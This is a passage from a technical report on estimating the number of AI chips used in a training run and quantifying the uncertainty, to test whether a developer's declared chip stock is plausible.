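| 12.8%, including downtime | 21.9 calendar days | 6,100 |
| 18%, excluding downtime | 16.9 productive days | 5,700 |
| 12.8%, including downtime | 16.9 productive days | 8,000 |
| 18%, excluding downtime | 21.9 calendar days | 4,400 |

The first row necessarily gives the true number of chips, since its 12.8% was calculated from that number. The second row is a real check, and its estimate is within 8% of the true number. The third row subtracts the downtime twice and overestimates the stock by 30%, which could make an honest company look as if it were hiding chips. The fourth row never subtracts the downtime and underestimates the stock by 29%.

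Published chip-hours can hide the same problem. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) lists the hours for each stage of training an Indian model. The hours for the long-text stage include startup and recovery, but the list as a whole leaves out retries and discarded runs, so the total combines hours counted in two different ways.

### Narrowing the range for utilisation

Even a figure from the developer can be wrong. Pedersen and colleagues describe a job on 288 chips at Nvidia for which the training software reported 54% utilisation, while hardware counters showed 26%. The software had miscounted the arithmetic for an unusual model design. Across several large Nvidia clusters, utilisation averaged only about 20% over two weeks, below the 35% to 50% that the company considers healthy. Teams that publish their utilisation have probably worked harder than most to raise it, so unpublished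 runs may well be less efficient.

An outsider can still narrow the 20% to 60% range for utilisation. If the weights are public, the analyst knows whether the model is a mixture of experts and can look for training runs of similar models on the same chip. The date of the training run also matters, because software improves. In tests that Patel and Nishball report, utilisation for a model the size of GPT-3 on 128 H100s rose from 34% to 54% during 2024 through better software alone.

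The chip maker's benchmarks give a useful upper limit on utilisation, because its engineers tune them carefully and the runs are too short for many failures to occur. For Llama 3 405B on H100s in BF16, the benchmark reached 54%, while Meta reached 41% in the actual training run. At 54%, the run in the example would have needed 2,550 chips, which is roughly the smallest stock that could have done the work in BF16.

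Some benchmarks also give tokens per second, which lets the analyst estimate the number of chips without using training compute, peak throughput or utilisation. An error in the formula for counting operations would therefore not affect the result. Nvidia's software trains Qwen3-235B at 2,132 tokens per second on each H100. At that speed, training a model of this design on 15 trillion tokens in 85 days would take about 960 H100s, assuming no downtime. The true number would be somewhat higher, because the benchmark forces the work to spread evenly over the experts, which real training does not quite achieve.

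### Precision

Chip makers publish peak throughput, so the main doubt is which number format the developer used. On an H100, going from BF16 to FP8 doubles the peak. (Nvidia also quotes figures twice as high again for calculations in which half of the parameters are zero. Ordinary training does not benefit from this, so the analyst needs the "dense" figure.)

Utilisation can take any value within its range, but precision is a choice between a few formats. At 35% utilisation, the example requires 3,900 H100s in BF16 or 2,000 in FP8. Their geometric mean, 2,800, is not right for either format. It is better to calculate both cases and judge how likely each is.

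The type of chip limits which numerical precisions a developer can use in training. Nvidia introduced 8-bit floating-point arithmetic in the generation that includes the H100, and 4-bit arithmetic with Blackwell. So a company that has declared only A100s must have trained in 16 bits or more, while a company with Blackwell chips could have used 16, 8 or 4 bits. Beam's developers trained mainly in BF16, a 16-bit format, on GB300s, even though Blackwell chips like these support lower precision.

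Sources differ slightly on peak speed even for the same chip and format. *LatentMoE* (2026) lists a 4-bit peak of 10,000 trillion operations per second for the GB200, which implies 2,500 trillion in 16-bit arithmetic. The utilisation figures for Cosmos 3 imply a peak of about 2,250 trillion. This 11% difference is small compared with the factor of two between formats.

An analyst needs to know which peak a utilisation figure refers to. Suppose a developer trains in FP8 on H100s and reports 40% utilisation, calculated against the BF16 peak. Each chip then delivered 396 trillion FLOP per second, which is 20% of the FP8 peak. The analyst will get the correct chip count by using 40% with the BF16 peak or 20% with the FP8 peak, but using 40% with the FP8 peak will give half the correct count.

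A published result can easily give two very different utilisation figures, depending on which precision's peak it is compared with. Nvidia's benchmark for DeepSeek-V3 on 1,024 H100s, in FP8, reached 368 trillion FLOP per second per chip. That looks healthy at 37% of the BF16 peak but poor at 19% of the FP8 peak. Tao and colleagues reached 858 trillion on B300s with an 8-bit format, which is 38% of the 16-bit peak or 19% of the 8-bit peak.

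### Training in 4 bits

By 2026, 4-bit training had moved beyond small experiments. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that Nvidia pretrained a model with 55 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens in NVFP4, its own 4-bit format. That took about 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, two thirds of the compute in the example. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports that Nvidia had already used NVFP4 for the whole pretraining run of a smaller model.

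These runs did not use 4-bit arithmetic everywhere. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, Nvidia kept the last 15% of the network and several other parts in higher precision, which seems to be necessary. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model with 4 bits in all layers, and training became unstable after 300 billion tokens. With the last 15% in BF16, the same model trained stably to a trillion tokens, with a loss less than 1.2% above that of a BF16 run. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, the gap averaged less than 0.4% in Nvidia's tests.

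The higher-precision parts limit the speed. If 85% of the arithmetic runs four times as fast as in BF16 and the remaining 15% runs no faster, the total time falls to 0.85/4 + 0.15, or 36% of the BF16 time, so the arithmetic is 2.8 times as fast overall instead of four times. Real gains have been smaller still. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) reports a measured speed-up of only about 20% over BF16 for a small language model. Nvidia reports up to 1.4 times the speed of FP8 on the same GB200 system.

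For the example on GB200s, 35% utilisation in BF16 gives about 1,560 chips. A 20% speed-up would reduce this to 1,300. An analyst who put the 4-bit peak into the formula and kept utilisation at 35% would get 390.

Technical reports, training code and the developer's earlier models are better evidence of training precision than the format of the released weights. Nvidia, for example, published the base version of Nemotron 3 Ultra in BF16, although it had trained the model mostly in 4 bits. The weights may still contain other traces of the hardware.

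### Duration

The most advanced models usually take two to four months to train, or about 60 to 120 days, according to Erben and colleagues. The example needs 5,600 H100s if training takes 60 days and 2,800 if it takes 120. The assumed 85 days is the geometric mean of those two durations.

Some runs are much shorter. Pretraining took 22 days for Beam and 23 days for EngGPT2. The example would need about 15,000 H100s to finish in 22 days.

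The number of chips can also change during training. EngGPT2's pretraining took about 235,000 chip-hours over 23 days, an average of 426 chips, although the developers used up to 512 at a time. They then ran a later stage on only 64. Beam's pretraining used 6,144 chips, and the four weeks of reinforcement learning that followed used about 10,500. The formula gives the average number of chips over the period the analyst enters. A company must have had access to at least that many, and possibly many more.

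To show that a declared stock is too small, the analyst needs to know the longest time the run could have taken. Erben and colleagues consider runs of more than a year unlikely, citing a 2022 analysis by Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI. The argument is that chips and training methods keep improving, so a company that starts later can overtake one that started earlier with worse ones.

A simple model shows where the limit comes from. Suppose progress multiplies what a chip budget can achieve by a factor r each year, and a run cannot use any improvement that appears after it has started. A run of L years that has to finish on a fixed date then achieves a result proportional to

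L × r^(−L)

A longer run has more time but starts with older technology. The best length is 1 / ln r years, where r is the factor by which progress multiplies the result each year. That is 17 months if progress doubles the result each year, 11 months if it triples it, and less than seven months at the sixfold yearly improvement that Ho and colleagues estimate for training methods alone.

A developer could exceed this limit, though. In the same model, a run of twice the best length still achieves 74% of the best possible result, a loss that a developer with something to hide might accept. The disadvantage of starting early is also smaller than the model implies, because developers improve their software during a run. For example, a software upgrade partway through Trinity Large's training made it about 5% faster. A company that cannot buy newer chips also has less to gain by waiting.

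Dates can give a firmer limit. Training must end before the release, with enough time left for any later stages and for testing. The start is harder to establish. Companies often publish a cut-off date for their training data. The newest code in Nemotron 3 Ultra's data was from 30 September 2025, and the model came out in June 2026. If Nvidia had used this code from the beginning, pretraining could have lasted at most eight or nine months. But a developer can add newer data during a run, so a cut-off date proves only that some of the training took place after it. Nvidia did change its data mixture after 15 trillion tokens.

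The type of chip can provide a better starting date. Patel and Nishball wrote in August 2025 that even the most advanced operators could not yet do very large training runs on GB200 racks. If they were right, a very large model trained on those racks and released at the end of 2025 could not have taken much more than four months to train.

### Errors that move together

The benchmarks suggest that 60% utilisation is harder to achieve in FP8 than in BF16, so multiplying the extremes of each input's range may make the lowest estimate of the stock too low. In the example, this method gives a range from 1,150 H100s, at 60% utilisation in FP8, to 6,900, at 20% utilisation in BF16.

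| Model and chip | Utilisation in BF16 | Utilisation in 8 bits | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B, H100 | 54% | 43% | 1.6 |
| GPT-3 175B, H100 | 54% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Llama 3 70B, H100 | 54% | 36% | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3, GB200 | 34% | 21% | 1.2 |

The first three rows come from Patel and Nishball, and the last follows from the throughput in Nvidia's benchmarks. Each utilisation figure is a percentage of the peak for its own format.

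Utilisation falls because the lower precision speeds up the large multiplications but not everything else. According to *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core*, these multiplications take about 70% of the running time for Llama 3 405B and less than half for DeepSeek-V3. If they alone became twice as fast, the whole run would be 1.5 times as fast for Llama and at most 1.3 times as fast for DeepSeek-V3, which is close to what the benchmarks show.

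Switching the example from BF16 to FP8 would therefore reduce the count from 3,900 to between 2,500 and 3,300, rather than 2,000. Replacing 60% utilisation with 43%, the highest of these 8-bit figures, also raises the lower end of the whole range from 1,150 chips to 1,600. Treating precision and utilisation as independent makes the range too wide, so a company that had declared 1,300 H100s would wrongly seem to have declared enough. The simplest remedy is to estimate each chip's delivered throughput as a single quantity, from runs in the same format.

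Training compute and utilisation can be linked in a similar way. Suppose the analyst does not know whether a model is dense or a mixture of experts that uses an eighth of its parameters at a time. A mixture of experts would cut the training compute by a factor of eight, but it would probably lower utilisation too. If utilisation fell by the factor of 1.4 that Meta measured on A100s, the chip count would fall by a factor of less than six.

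Duration and utilisation are linked through the size of the cluster, and treating them as independent causes the opposite error, making the range too narrow. A shorter run needs more chips, and larger clusters tend to lose more time to communication and failures. When Megatron-Turing NLG's training was scaled from 280 servers to 420, the throughput of each chip fell from 126 to 113 trillion FLOP per second, so 50% more chips made training only about 35% faster. If that trend continued, finishing in half the time would take 2.6 times as many chips instead of twice as many. The 60-to-120-day range would then correspond to between 6,300 and 2,500 H100s instead of between 5,600 and 2,800.

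The effect is sometimes weaker. The Megatron-Turing developers kept the batch (the amount of text processed between adjustments to the model) the same size as they added chips, so each chip had less work. In the benchmarks Patel and Nishball report, the batch grew with the cluster, and utilisation for Llama 3 70B in BF16 fell by less than one percentage point between 64 and 2,048 H100s. In FP8 it fell from 38.1% to 35.5%. Developers cannot enlarge the batch indefinitely, because beyond a certain size a larger batch barely speeds up learning.

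Losses from failures also grow with the cluster. In Epoch AI's model, if the developer saves progress at the best intervals, the share of time lost to saving and repeating work is proportional to the square root of the number of chips. Four times as many chips as Meta used would raise that share from 2.1% to 4.2%. Time spent restarting adds to this loss and grows in direct proportion to the number of failures. For a run like Beam's, with about an hour lost at each restart, a cluster twice the size would lose roughly twice as large a share of its time.

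## Combining the errors into one interval

Each input now has a range, and the analyst needs a single range for the chip count. The three common methods are multiplying all the extremes, adding up the variances, and simulating the calculation many times. They give very different answers for the same inputs.

The example uses the ranges from the previous section and assigns equal probability to BF16 and FP8. The centre of each range is the geometric mean of its two ends, and the error factor is the upper end divided by the centre.

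| Input | Range | Centre | Error factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | depends on the grade of the estimate | 10²⁵ FLOP | 3, 10 or 31 |
| Peak throughput of an H100 | 989 trillion (BF16) or 1,978 trillion (FP8) | 1,399 trillion | 1.41 |
| Utilisation | 20% to 60% | 34.6% | 1.73 |
| Duration | 60 to 120 days | 84.9 days | 1.41 |

An 84.9-day run lasts 7.331 × 10⁶ seconds, so the central estimate is

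N = 10²⁵ / (1.399 × 10¹⁵ × 0.3464 × 7.331 × 10⁶) ≈ 2,815

or about 2,800 H100s. It is lower than the earlier 4,000 because FP8 is now a possibility, and it is only a midpoint between the two formats. The calculation also treats the ranges for utilisation and duration as 90% intervals, although Erben and colleagues only describe them as typical.

### Multiplying the extremes

The simplest method is to assume the worst about everything at once. If training compute has an error factor of 3, the smallest chip count comes from a third of the estimated compute, FP8, 60% utilisation and 120 days:

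3.33 × 10²⁴ / (1.978 × 10¹⁵ × 0.6 × 1.037 × 10⁷) ≈ 270

If the training run used three times the estimated compute and ran in BF16 at 20% utilisation for 60 days, it required about 29,000 chips. The combined error factor is the product of the four individual factors, 3 × 1.41 × 1.73 × 1.41, or about 10. If the factor for training compute is 10 or 31 instead of 3, the combined factor becomes 35 or 107.

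The range from 270 to 29,000 chips is much too wide to be a 90% interval. Compute, utilisation and duration each have a 5% chance of falling beyond the end of their range that gives a lower chip count, and there is a 50% chance that the training used FP8. If the errors are independent, all four happen together about once in 16,000 cases. With the bell-shaped errors assumed below, the range would contain the true count more than 99% of the time.

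Engineers used to overstate uncertainty on purpose, to be safe. *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), the standard guide usually known as the GUM, argues against this. It is published by JCGM, a joint committee of eight international organisations concerned with measurement. Overstating uncertainty can also do harm, for example by leading people to throw away good products, and it is usually impossible to know which direction is safer. That is certainly true here, because an interval that is too wide protects companies that cheat as well as honest ones.

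### Adding the variances

Independent errors partly cancel. A utilisation guess that is too high makes the chip count too low, but the duration guess may well be too low, which would make the count too high. The GUM's method accounts for this by adding variances instead of multiplying extremes.

The *standard deviation*, σ, measures how widely a quantity is spread around its average, and the variance is its square. When independent quantities are added or subtracted, their variances add. The chip count itself is not a sum, but its natural logarithm is:

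ln N = ln C − ln P − ln U − ln T

JCGM notes that the logarithmic version is exact for formulas of this kind, whereas the GUM's general method is an approximation that works best for small errors. The logarithmic version is therefore considerably better when errors are a factor of 3 or more.

To get a standard deviation from an error factor, assume that the logarithm follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. (The quantity itself is then said to be log-normal.) Ninety per cent of a normal distribution lies within 1.645 standard deviations of the centre, so

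σ = ln(error factor) / 1.645

Precision needs different treatment because it has only two possible values. Each lies 0.347 from their midpoint on the logarithmic scale, so if the two are equally likely, the standard deviation is also 0.347.

| Input | ln(error factor) | σ | σ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute, error factor 3 | 1.099 | 0.668 | 0.446 |
| Compute, error factor 10 | 2.303 | 1.400 | 1.959 |
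| Compute, error factor 31 | 3.434 | 2.088 | 4.358 |
| Precision | 0.347 | 0.347 | 0.120 |
| Utilisation | 0.549 | 0.334 | 0.112 |
| Duration | 0.347 | 0.211 | 0.044 |

With an error factor of 3 for compute, the calculation goes as follows:

1. The variances add up to 0.446 + 0.120 + 0.112 + 0.044 = 0.722.
2. The square root of 0.722 is 0.850, the standard deviation of ln N.
3. Multiplying by 1.645 gives 1.398.
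4. The error factor of the chip count is e^1.398, or about 4.0.

The 90% interval therefore runs from 2,815 / 4.05 to 2,815 × 4.05, or about 700 to 11,400 H100s. The same steps give the intervals for the other two cases.

| Error factor of compute | Total variance | Error factor of chip count | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.722 | 4.0 | 700 to 11,400 |
| 10 | 2.235 | 11.7 | 240 to 33,000 |
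| 31 | 4.634 | 34.5 | 82 to 97,000 |

### What better information is worth

Because variances add, it is easy to see how much each input contributes to the total.

| Error factor of compute | Compute | Precision | Utilisation | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 62% | 17% | 15% | 6% |
| 10 | 88% | 5% | 5% | 2% |
| 31 | 94% | 3% | 2% | 1% |

Even in the best of these cases, most of the uncertainty comes from training compute. Suppose the analyst somehow learned one of the other inputs exactly. The error factor of the chip count would fall by surprisingly little:

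| Learned exactly | Compute factor 3 | Compute factor 10 | Compute factor 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.0 | 11.7 | 34.5 |
| Duration | 3.9 | 11.4 | 33.9 |
| Utilisation | 3.6 | 11.0 | 33.1 |
| Precision | 3.6 | 10.9 | 32.9 |
| All three | 3.0 | 10.0 | 31.0 |

If an analyst has only a speculative compute estimate, the chip count would still be uncertain by a factor of 31 even with complete hardware logs, apart from the number of chips. Improving the compute estimate reduces the uncertainty far more. If its error factor falls from 10 to 3, for example because the developer has published the number of training tokens, the error factor of the chip count falls from 11.7 to 4.0.

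The hardware inputs matter more once compute is well known. If the analyst knew compute exactly, the other three inputs would still leave an error factor of 2.4, and precision and utilisation would each account for roughly two fifths of the variance. Refining those two estimates is therefore worthwhile for a model with public weights and a credible token count, but mostly not for one known only from its benchmark scores.

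New information can also move the central estimate, which the variance shares do not measure. If the analyst learned that utilisation was 20%, the estimate would rise from 2,800 to 4,900 chips, but the interval around it would be only slightly narrower in relative terms.

### When the errors are linked

So far the calculation has assumed that the errors are independent. JCGM gives an example where this assumption greatly understates the uncertainty. Ten resistors, each calibrated against the same reference resistor, are connected in series. The reference's value is uncertain by 0.1 ohm. If it is off, all ten resistors are off in the same direction, so their total resistance is uncertain by 1 ohm. Treating the ten errors as independent would give only 0.32 ohm.

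Multiplying the extremes amounts to treating every input like those resistors, as though all the errors that raise the chip count always occurred together. The truth for a training run is somewhere in between, and the GUM handles it with *covariance* terms, which correct the total variance for each pair of linked errors. For the two pairs most relevant here, the formula becomes

σ²(ln N) = σ²_C + σ²_P + σ²_U + σ²_T + 2 r_UT σ_U σ_T − 2 r_CU σ_C σ_U

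Each r is a correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two errors move together. The r terms have different signs because errors in the same direction reinforce each other for utilisation and duration, which are both divisors, but partly cancel for compute and utilisation, since one is divided by the other.

Shorter runs need larger clusters, which tend to have lower utilisation, so r_UT should be positive. The Megatron-Turing figures in the previous section give a rough idea of its size. If their trend continued, halving the duration would reduce utilisation by a factor of about 1.3. On logarithmic scales that is a slope of 0.37, and multiplying the slope by σ_T / σ_U gives a correlation of about 0.23. The extra term is then

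2 × 0.23 × 0.334 × 0.211 ≈ 0.03

which raises the total variance from 0.72 to 0.75 and the error factor from 4.0 to 4.2. This correlation comes from a single model, but the exact value hardly matters. Even a perfect correlation between utilisation and duration would raise the error factor only to 4.6.

The link between compute and utilisation can matter more, because the compute error is so large. If the analyst does not know whether the model is a mixture of experts, a mistake about this would make both compute and utilisation too high, or both too low. With a correlation of 0.5, chosen purely for illustration, the extra term is

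−2 × 0.5 × 0.668 × 0.334 ≈ −0.22

and the error factor falls from 4.0 to 3.2.

When there is too little information to evaluate these correlations, JCGM allows the covariances to be taken as zero. Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues (2004), in *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis*, call the idea that one may simply ignore correlations a pernicious myth. In the example, their caution seems right for compute and utilisation but unnecessary for utilisation and duration. An analyst can check which correlations matter in a minute by trying a few values of r.

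Sometimes the error in the assumed utilisation cancels completely. Epoch AI estimated the compute of ImageGPT, an image model from 2020, from a blog post that reported roughly 2,500 V100-days of training for the iGPT-L version. Epoch AI assumed 16-bit arithmetic and 30% utilisation, which gave 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. Dividing that figure by the same peak throughput and the same 30% gives back the 2,500 chip-days, whether or not 30% was correct. Dividing by 50% instead would wrongly give 1,500 chip-days. Adding a separate variance for utilisation would also be wrong, since that error has cancelled. The analyst therefore has to check how the compute estimate was made before combining the errors.

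### Simulating the calculation

A Monte Carlo simulation avoids most of the algebra. The computer draws a random value for each input from its range, calculates the chip count, and repeats this many times. The spread of the results is the answer. OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), a supplement to the GUM, sets out the procedure. (OIML, the International Organization of Legal Metrology, is one of JCGM's eight members.)

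Simulation is particularly useful for precision. In the previous section's benchmarks, 8-bit training was only about 1.2 to 1.6 times as fast as BF16. In the simulation, the analyst can draw a utilisation for BF16 and then, in half of the trials, multiply the chip's speed by a realistic gain:

```
repeat 1,000,000 times:
    compute     = 1e25  * exp(0.668 * normal())
    utilisation = 0.346 * exp(0.334 * normal())
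    seconds     = 7.33e6 * exp(0.211 * normal())
    throughput  = 9.89e14                       # BF16
    if random() < 0.5:                          # FP8
        throughput = throughput * 1.39 * exp(0.087 * normal())
    chips = compute / (throughput * utilisation * seconds)
    save chips
sort the saved values
print the values at positions 50,000, 500,000 and 950,000
```

normal() draws from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and random() draws a number between 0 and 1. The three printed values are the lower end of the 90% interval, the median and the upper end. For an error factor of 10, 0.668 becomes 1.400, and for a factor of 31 it becomes 2.088.

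OIML advises using at least 10,000 / (1 − p) trials for an interval that should contain a share p of the results, which means 100,000 trials for a 90% interval. A million trials, which a laptop can run in seconds, are often enough to get the length of a 95% interval right to one or two significant digits.

If FP8 always doubles the speed, the simulation gives the same interval as adding variances, 700 to 11,400 chips. With the realistic gain, the median rises to about 3,400 and the interval becomes 910 to 12,500. The lower end rises by the largest percentage, about 30%, because the lowest counts came mainly from trials that combined FP8 with implausibly high utilisation.

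| Error factor of compute | Multiplying extremes | Adding variances | Simulation with realistic FP8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 270 to 29,000 | 700 to 11,400 | 910 to 12,500 |
| 10 | 81 to 98,000 | 240 to 33,000 | 300 to 38,000 |
| 31 | 26 to 302,000 | 82 to 97,000 | 100 to 113,000 |

A declared stock of 500 H100s, for instance, is inside the first interval in the top row and outside the other two.

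The same technique can handle the other links. To make utilisation depend on duration, the analyst can draw the duration first and adjust utilisation accordingly. More generally, JCGM recommends including the common cause of two errors as a separate input instead of estimating a correlation.

Kumar and Manning (2025) used this kind of simulation in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* to forecast how many models would exceed the regulatory compute thresholds. They drew several inputs at random from ranges based partly on judgement, and got a 90% interval of 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. They combined two sources to estimate the growth rate of computing power, giving one three times the weight of the other. They acknowledge that this weighting is subjective and show the results for alternatives. They also ran their simulation on the years 2020 to 2023. Someone estimating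 chip counts could do the same with training runs whose chip counts are known.

### Testing the assumptions

A simulation is no better than the ranges and probabilities that go into it, and in this example many of those are guesses. Running a million trials can make the result look more authoritative than it is.

The interval of 700–11,400 chips assumes even odds that the training run used BF16 or FP8. If FP8 would double the speed, the interval becomes about 980–13,800 when the analyst thinks BF16 is 90% likely, and 580–8,100 when the analyst thinks FP8 is 90% likely. The lower end, which matters when somebody has declared too few chips, differs by a factor of 1.7 between these two cases. An analyst can improve on even odds by counting how often developers used each format for similar models on the same chips. Epoch AI's database has a field for the number format, which a language model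 helps to fill in, with an error rate of 4% on 192 models that Epoch AI checked.

The shape of the distribution also becomes a problem if the main remaining uncertainty is whether the run used FP8 or BF16 precision. Suppose compute, utilisation and duration are each known to within a factor of 1.1. Adding variances gives 1,560 to 5,100 chips, centred on 2,815. But the run needed either 1,700 to 2,350 chips (FP8) or 3,400 to 4,700 (BF16), and almost certainly not 2,815. OIML warns that the GUM's usual method may fail when the input that contributes the most uncertainty isn't normally distributed. In the three main cases compute contributes the most, so the FP8 and BF16 distributions merge into a single peak and the method works well.

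The width of the assumed utilisation range seems reasonable. Across the seven models listed in the previous section, taking 38% for Megatron-Turing, the logarithms of utilisation have a standard deviation of 0.29, close to the assumed 0.33. But the geometric mean is 28%, lower than the assumed 35%. Centring the range on 28% would raise the chip count from 2,800 to about 3,400, even before any correction for FP8.

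Seven models is a small sample, and they used different chips. By JCGM's formula, a standard deviation calculated from seven observations is itself uncertain by nearly 30%. With ten observations the uncertainty is still 24%, which is why JCGM says informed judgement can be as reliable as a small set of measurements.

The estimate also depends somewhat on whether the analyst spreads the probability evenly over percentages or over logarithms. Drawing utilisation evenly between 20% and 60%, and duration evenly between 60 and 120 days, lowers the centre from 2,800 chips to about 2,400, because half of the utilisation draws are then above 40% instead of above 35%.

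Epoch AI's error factors for compute are also judgements, and a mistake in them would widen the interval much more than a mistake about utilisation. Suppose that the true value lies within a factor of 3 only two thirds of the time, instead of 90%. The standard deviation is then 1.099 instead of 0.668, and the error factor of the chip count rises from 4.0 to 7.4. The same mistake about utilisation would raise it only to 4.8. Few disclosed figures are available to test how often the factor of 3 holds.

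A bias would be worse still, because widening an interval does not correct its center. JCGM's method is meant for estimates that have already been corrected for known biases. A year-old benchmark curve, for example, can make a compute estimate six times too high because training methods have improved since. The central estimate would then be about 17,000 chips instead of 2,800, and an error factor of 4 would give an interval of 4,200 to 68,000, which excludes the correct 2,800.

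Analysts can infer little about rare errors from a 90% interval. If errors follow a log-normal distribution, a compute estimate with an error factor of 3 is within a factor of 5.6 of the truth 99% of the time. For quantities known from only a few measurements, OIML uses the t-distribution, which has heavier tails. If the 90% interval stays the same, the t-distribution for four measurements gives a 99% interval that extends to a factor of 15. Analysts rarely have enough evidence to choose between these two distributions, so they should be wary of any conclusion that depends on whether the chance of an error is one in a hundred or one in a thousand.

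The log-normal curve also gives impossible utilisations, above 100%, in about one trial in 1,300. More importantly, about one trial in eleven has a utilisation above 54%, the best 16-bit H100 benchmark in the previous section. These trials produce low chip counts, and an analyst who trusts the benchmark can discard them.

### Calculating without a known distribution

The analyst can calculate with all the distributions that the evidence allows, rather than pick one and assume it is about right. The usual tool is a *probability box*, or p-box. *Constructing Probability Boxes and Dempster-Shafer Structures* (Ferson, Kreinovich and colleagues, 2003) describes how to build one.

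A cumulative probability curve gives, for every number of chips, the probability that the run needed no more than that many. If the analyst knows all the distributions, there is a single curve. A p-box has an upper and a lower curve, and the true curve lies somewhere between them. If the two coincide, the p-box is a precise distribution. At the other extreme, the p-box is a bare interval, and between its ends the curve can take any probability from 0 to 1.

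For example, if the analyst will say only that the probability that training used BF16 precision is between 10% and 90%, the lower end of the 90% interval is between 580 and 980 chips, and the upper end is between 8,100 and 13,800. This is less tidy than a single interval of 700 to 11,400, but it doesn't require the analyst to assume even odds.

Suppose instead that the analyst knows only that utilisation is between 20% and 60% and duration is between 60 and 120 days, and doesn't know the odds that training used FP8, which might double the speed. Compute is still log-normal with an error factor of 3. The most favourable combination of the three hardware inputs gives a median of about 810 chips and the least favourable gives about 9,800, so the true median is between those two. These limits hold however the inputs are correlated. Ferson and colleagues note in their report on dependence that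 it usually stops mattering when one of two inputs is known only as an interval.

Adding variances gives an 11% probability that the run needed fewer than 1,000 H100s. The p-box gives a range of 0.03% to 62% for the same probability, so the 11% comes largely from assumptions about how utilisation, duration and precision are distributed within their limits.

The outer limits of this p-box's 90% interval are 270 and 29,000 chips, the same as those from multiplying the extremes. Multiplying the extremes is therefore useful, provided the limits on the hardware inputs are firm. The guarantee is weaker if utilisation and duration, like compute, are only 90% likely to be within their ranges. Each of the three inputs then has a 10% chance of being outside its range, so the chance that at least one is outside could be as high as 30%, depending on how the errors are linked. The interval is then guaranteed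 only to have at least a 70% chance of containing the true count, compared with over 99% under the earlier log-normal assumptions.

Hardware information also looks more useful in a p-box than in the variance shares, which suggested that it would help little. If the analyst can establish that the developer trained in BF16 and that the run lasted no more than 90 days, the highest possible probability that the run needed fewer than 1,000 chips falls from 62% to 12%.

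## When the interval rules out a declared stock

An analyst can compare the interval for the required chip count with the declared stock. A stock somewhat below the central estimate doesn't prove the declaration false, so the analyst needs a rule for how far below it the stock must be to be ruled out.

### The rule

An estimate *excludes* a declared stock at 95% confidence if the calculation gives a probability below 5% that the run needed so few chips. This means that the stock is below the lower end of the 90% interval. As a formula, the estimate excludes a stock S if

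S < N / e^(1.645σ)

where N is the central estimate and σ is the standard deviation of its logarithm. For 99% confidence, 2.326 replaces 1.645. The example's central estimate of 2,815 H100s gives these limits:

| Error factor of compute | 95% limit | Central estimate divided by limit | 99% limit | Central estimate divided by limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 700 chips | 4 | 390 chips | 7 |
| 10 | 240 chips | 12 | 87 chips | 32 |
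| 31 | 82 chips | 35 | 19 chips | 150 |

The 99% limits are less reliable than the 95% ones, because they depend on how common very large errors are.

These limits are one-sided, with 5% of the probability below them. A two-sided 95% interval leaves only 2.5% below its lower end, which would reduce the limit in the first row from 700 chips to 530. A declared stock of 600 H100s would then contradict the one-sided limit but not the two-sided one.

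The company at the start of this report declared 1,000 H100s, which is above the limit in all three rows. Many companies that understate their stock would also be above it. A developer that used 2,815 chips could declare 710 and stay above the limit in the first row, hiding three quarters of its stock. In the last row, it could declare 83 and hide 97%.

The rule doesn't use the upper end of the interval, because a training run sets a minimum on a developer's stock but no maximum. Regulators who start from the chips have the opposite problem, since, as Erben and colleagues point out, the computing capacity a customer rents from a cloud provider gives only an upper bound on the size of its training run.

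A fixed ratio would correspond to different confidence levels for different models, although it would be simpler to use. Suppose an inspector used the tenfold gap that Erben and colleagues mention for compute estimates, and objected whenever the central chip estimate was ten times the declared stock. In the example, the inspector would have 99.7% confidence in the objection with a compute error factor of 3, but only 94% with a factor of 10 and 86% with a factor of 31.

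### From a large estimate to a false declaration

Even when the estimate rules out the declared stock, an inspector has to accept several more premises before concluding that the declaration is false, and the developer can dispute every one of them.

1. The estimate of training compute is not biased upwards. The developer can answer that outsiders usually guess too high, as McCandlish did about Claude models, according to IT之家. The interval allows for random errors but not for a bias of this kind.
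2. The developer did all of the training. It may instead have started from weights that another company had published, or merged several existing models. If somebody else did 80% of the work in the example, the developer's own share needed about 560 H100s, and the 95% limit falls from 700 to 140.
3. The chips worked no faster, and the run lasted no longer, than the analyst's ranges allow. But the developer decides much of this, which is the most serious objection to the whole argument.
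4. The run used only declared chips. The developer may have rented others, perhaps from several cloud providers at once. Shavit also considers owners who each contribute a few chips to a shared run, and notes that a government could force companies to take part.
5. The declared number describes the chips the developer had during the run. A count from the wrong month can be far off.
6. If the developer used more chips than it declared, the declaration is false. That depends on what the declaration had to cover. Rented chips or those of a subsidiary may fall outside it. A false number can also be a clerical mistake.

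An estimate can be quite wrong without ruling out an honestly declared stock. In the comments under backslashN's post, Nesov lowered his guess for the Claude Opus 4 models from the equivalent of 50,000 H100s to 25,000. If the second figure is right and Anthropic had declared that number, the first guess would have been twice the declared stock. That is much less than the fourfold gap needed to rule out a declaration even with a compute error factor of 3.

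Whether the run used outside chips is hard to settle by looking for a second site. Scher and Thiergart calculate that 5,000 H100s need only about 6 megawatts, and they cite an estimate that roughly 500 data centres worldwide have more than 10 megawatts. Any of these would be large enough for the run in the example. Their number is uncertain, and Koopmanschap and Barten quote a range of 335 to 1,325 for data centres of that size, counting only labelled ones.

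The comparison also assumes that all the declared chips were devoted to the run. That is rarely true, since companies also use their chips to serve customers and try out ideas, and they abandon some training runs halfway. If half of a company's chips were busy with other work, it needed twice the stock that the formula gives. The assumption therefore lets some false declarations pass, but it cannot make an honest one look false.

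### The developer's choices

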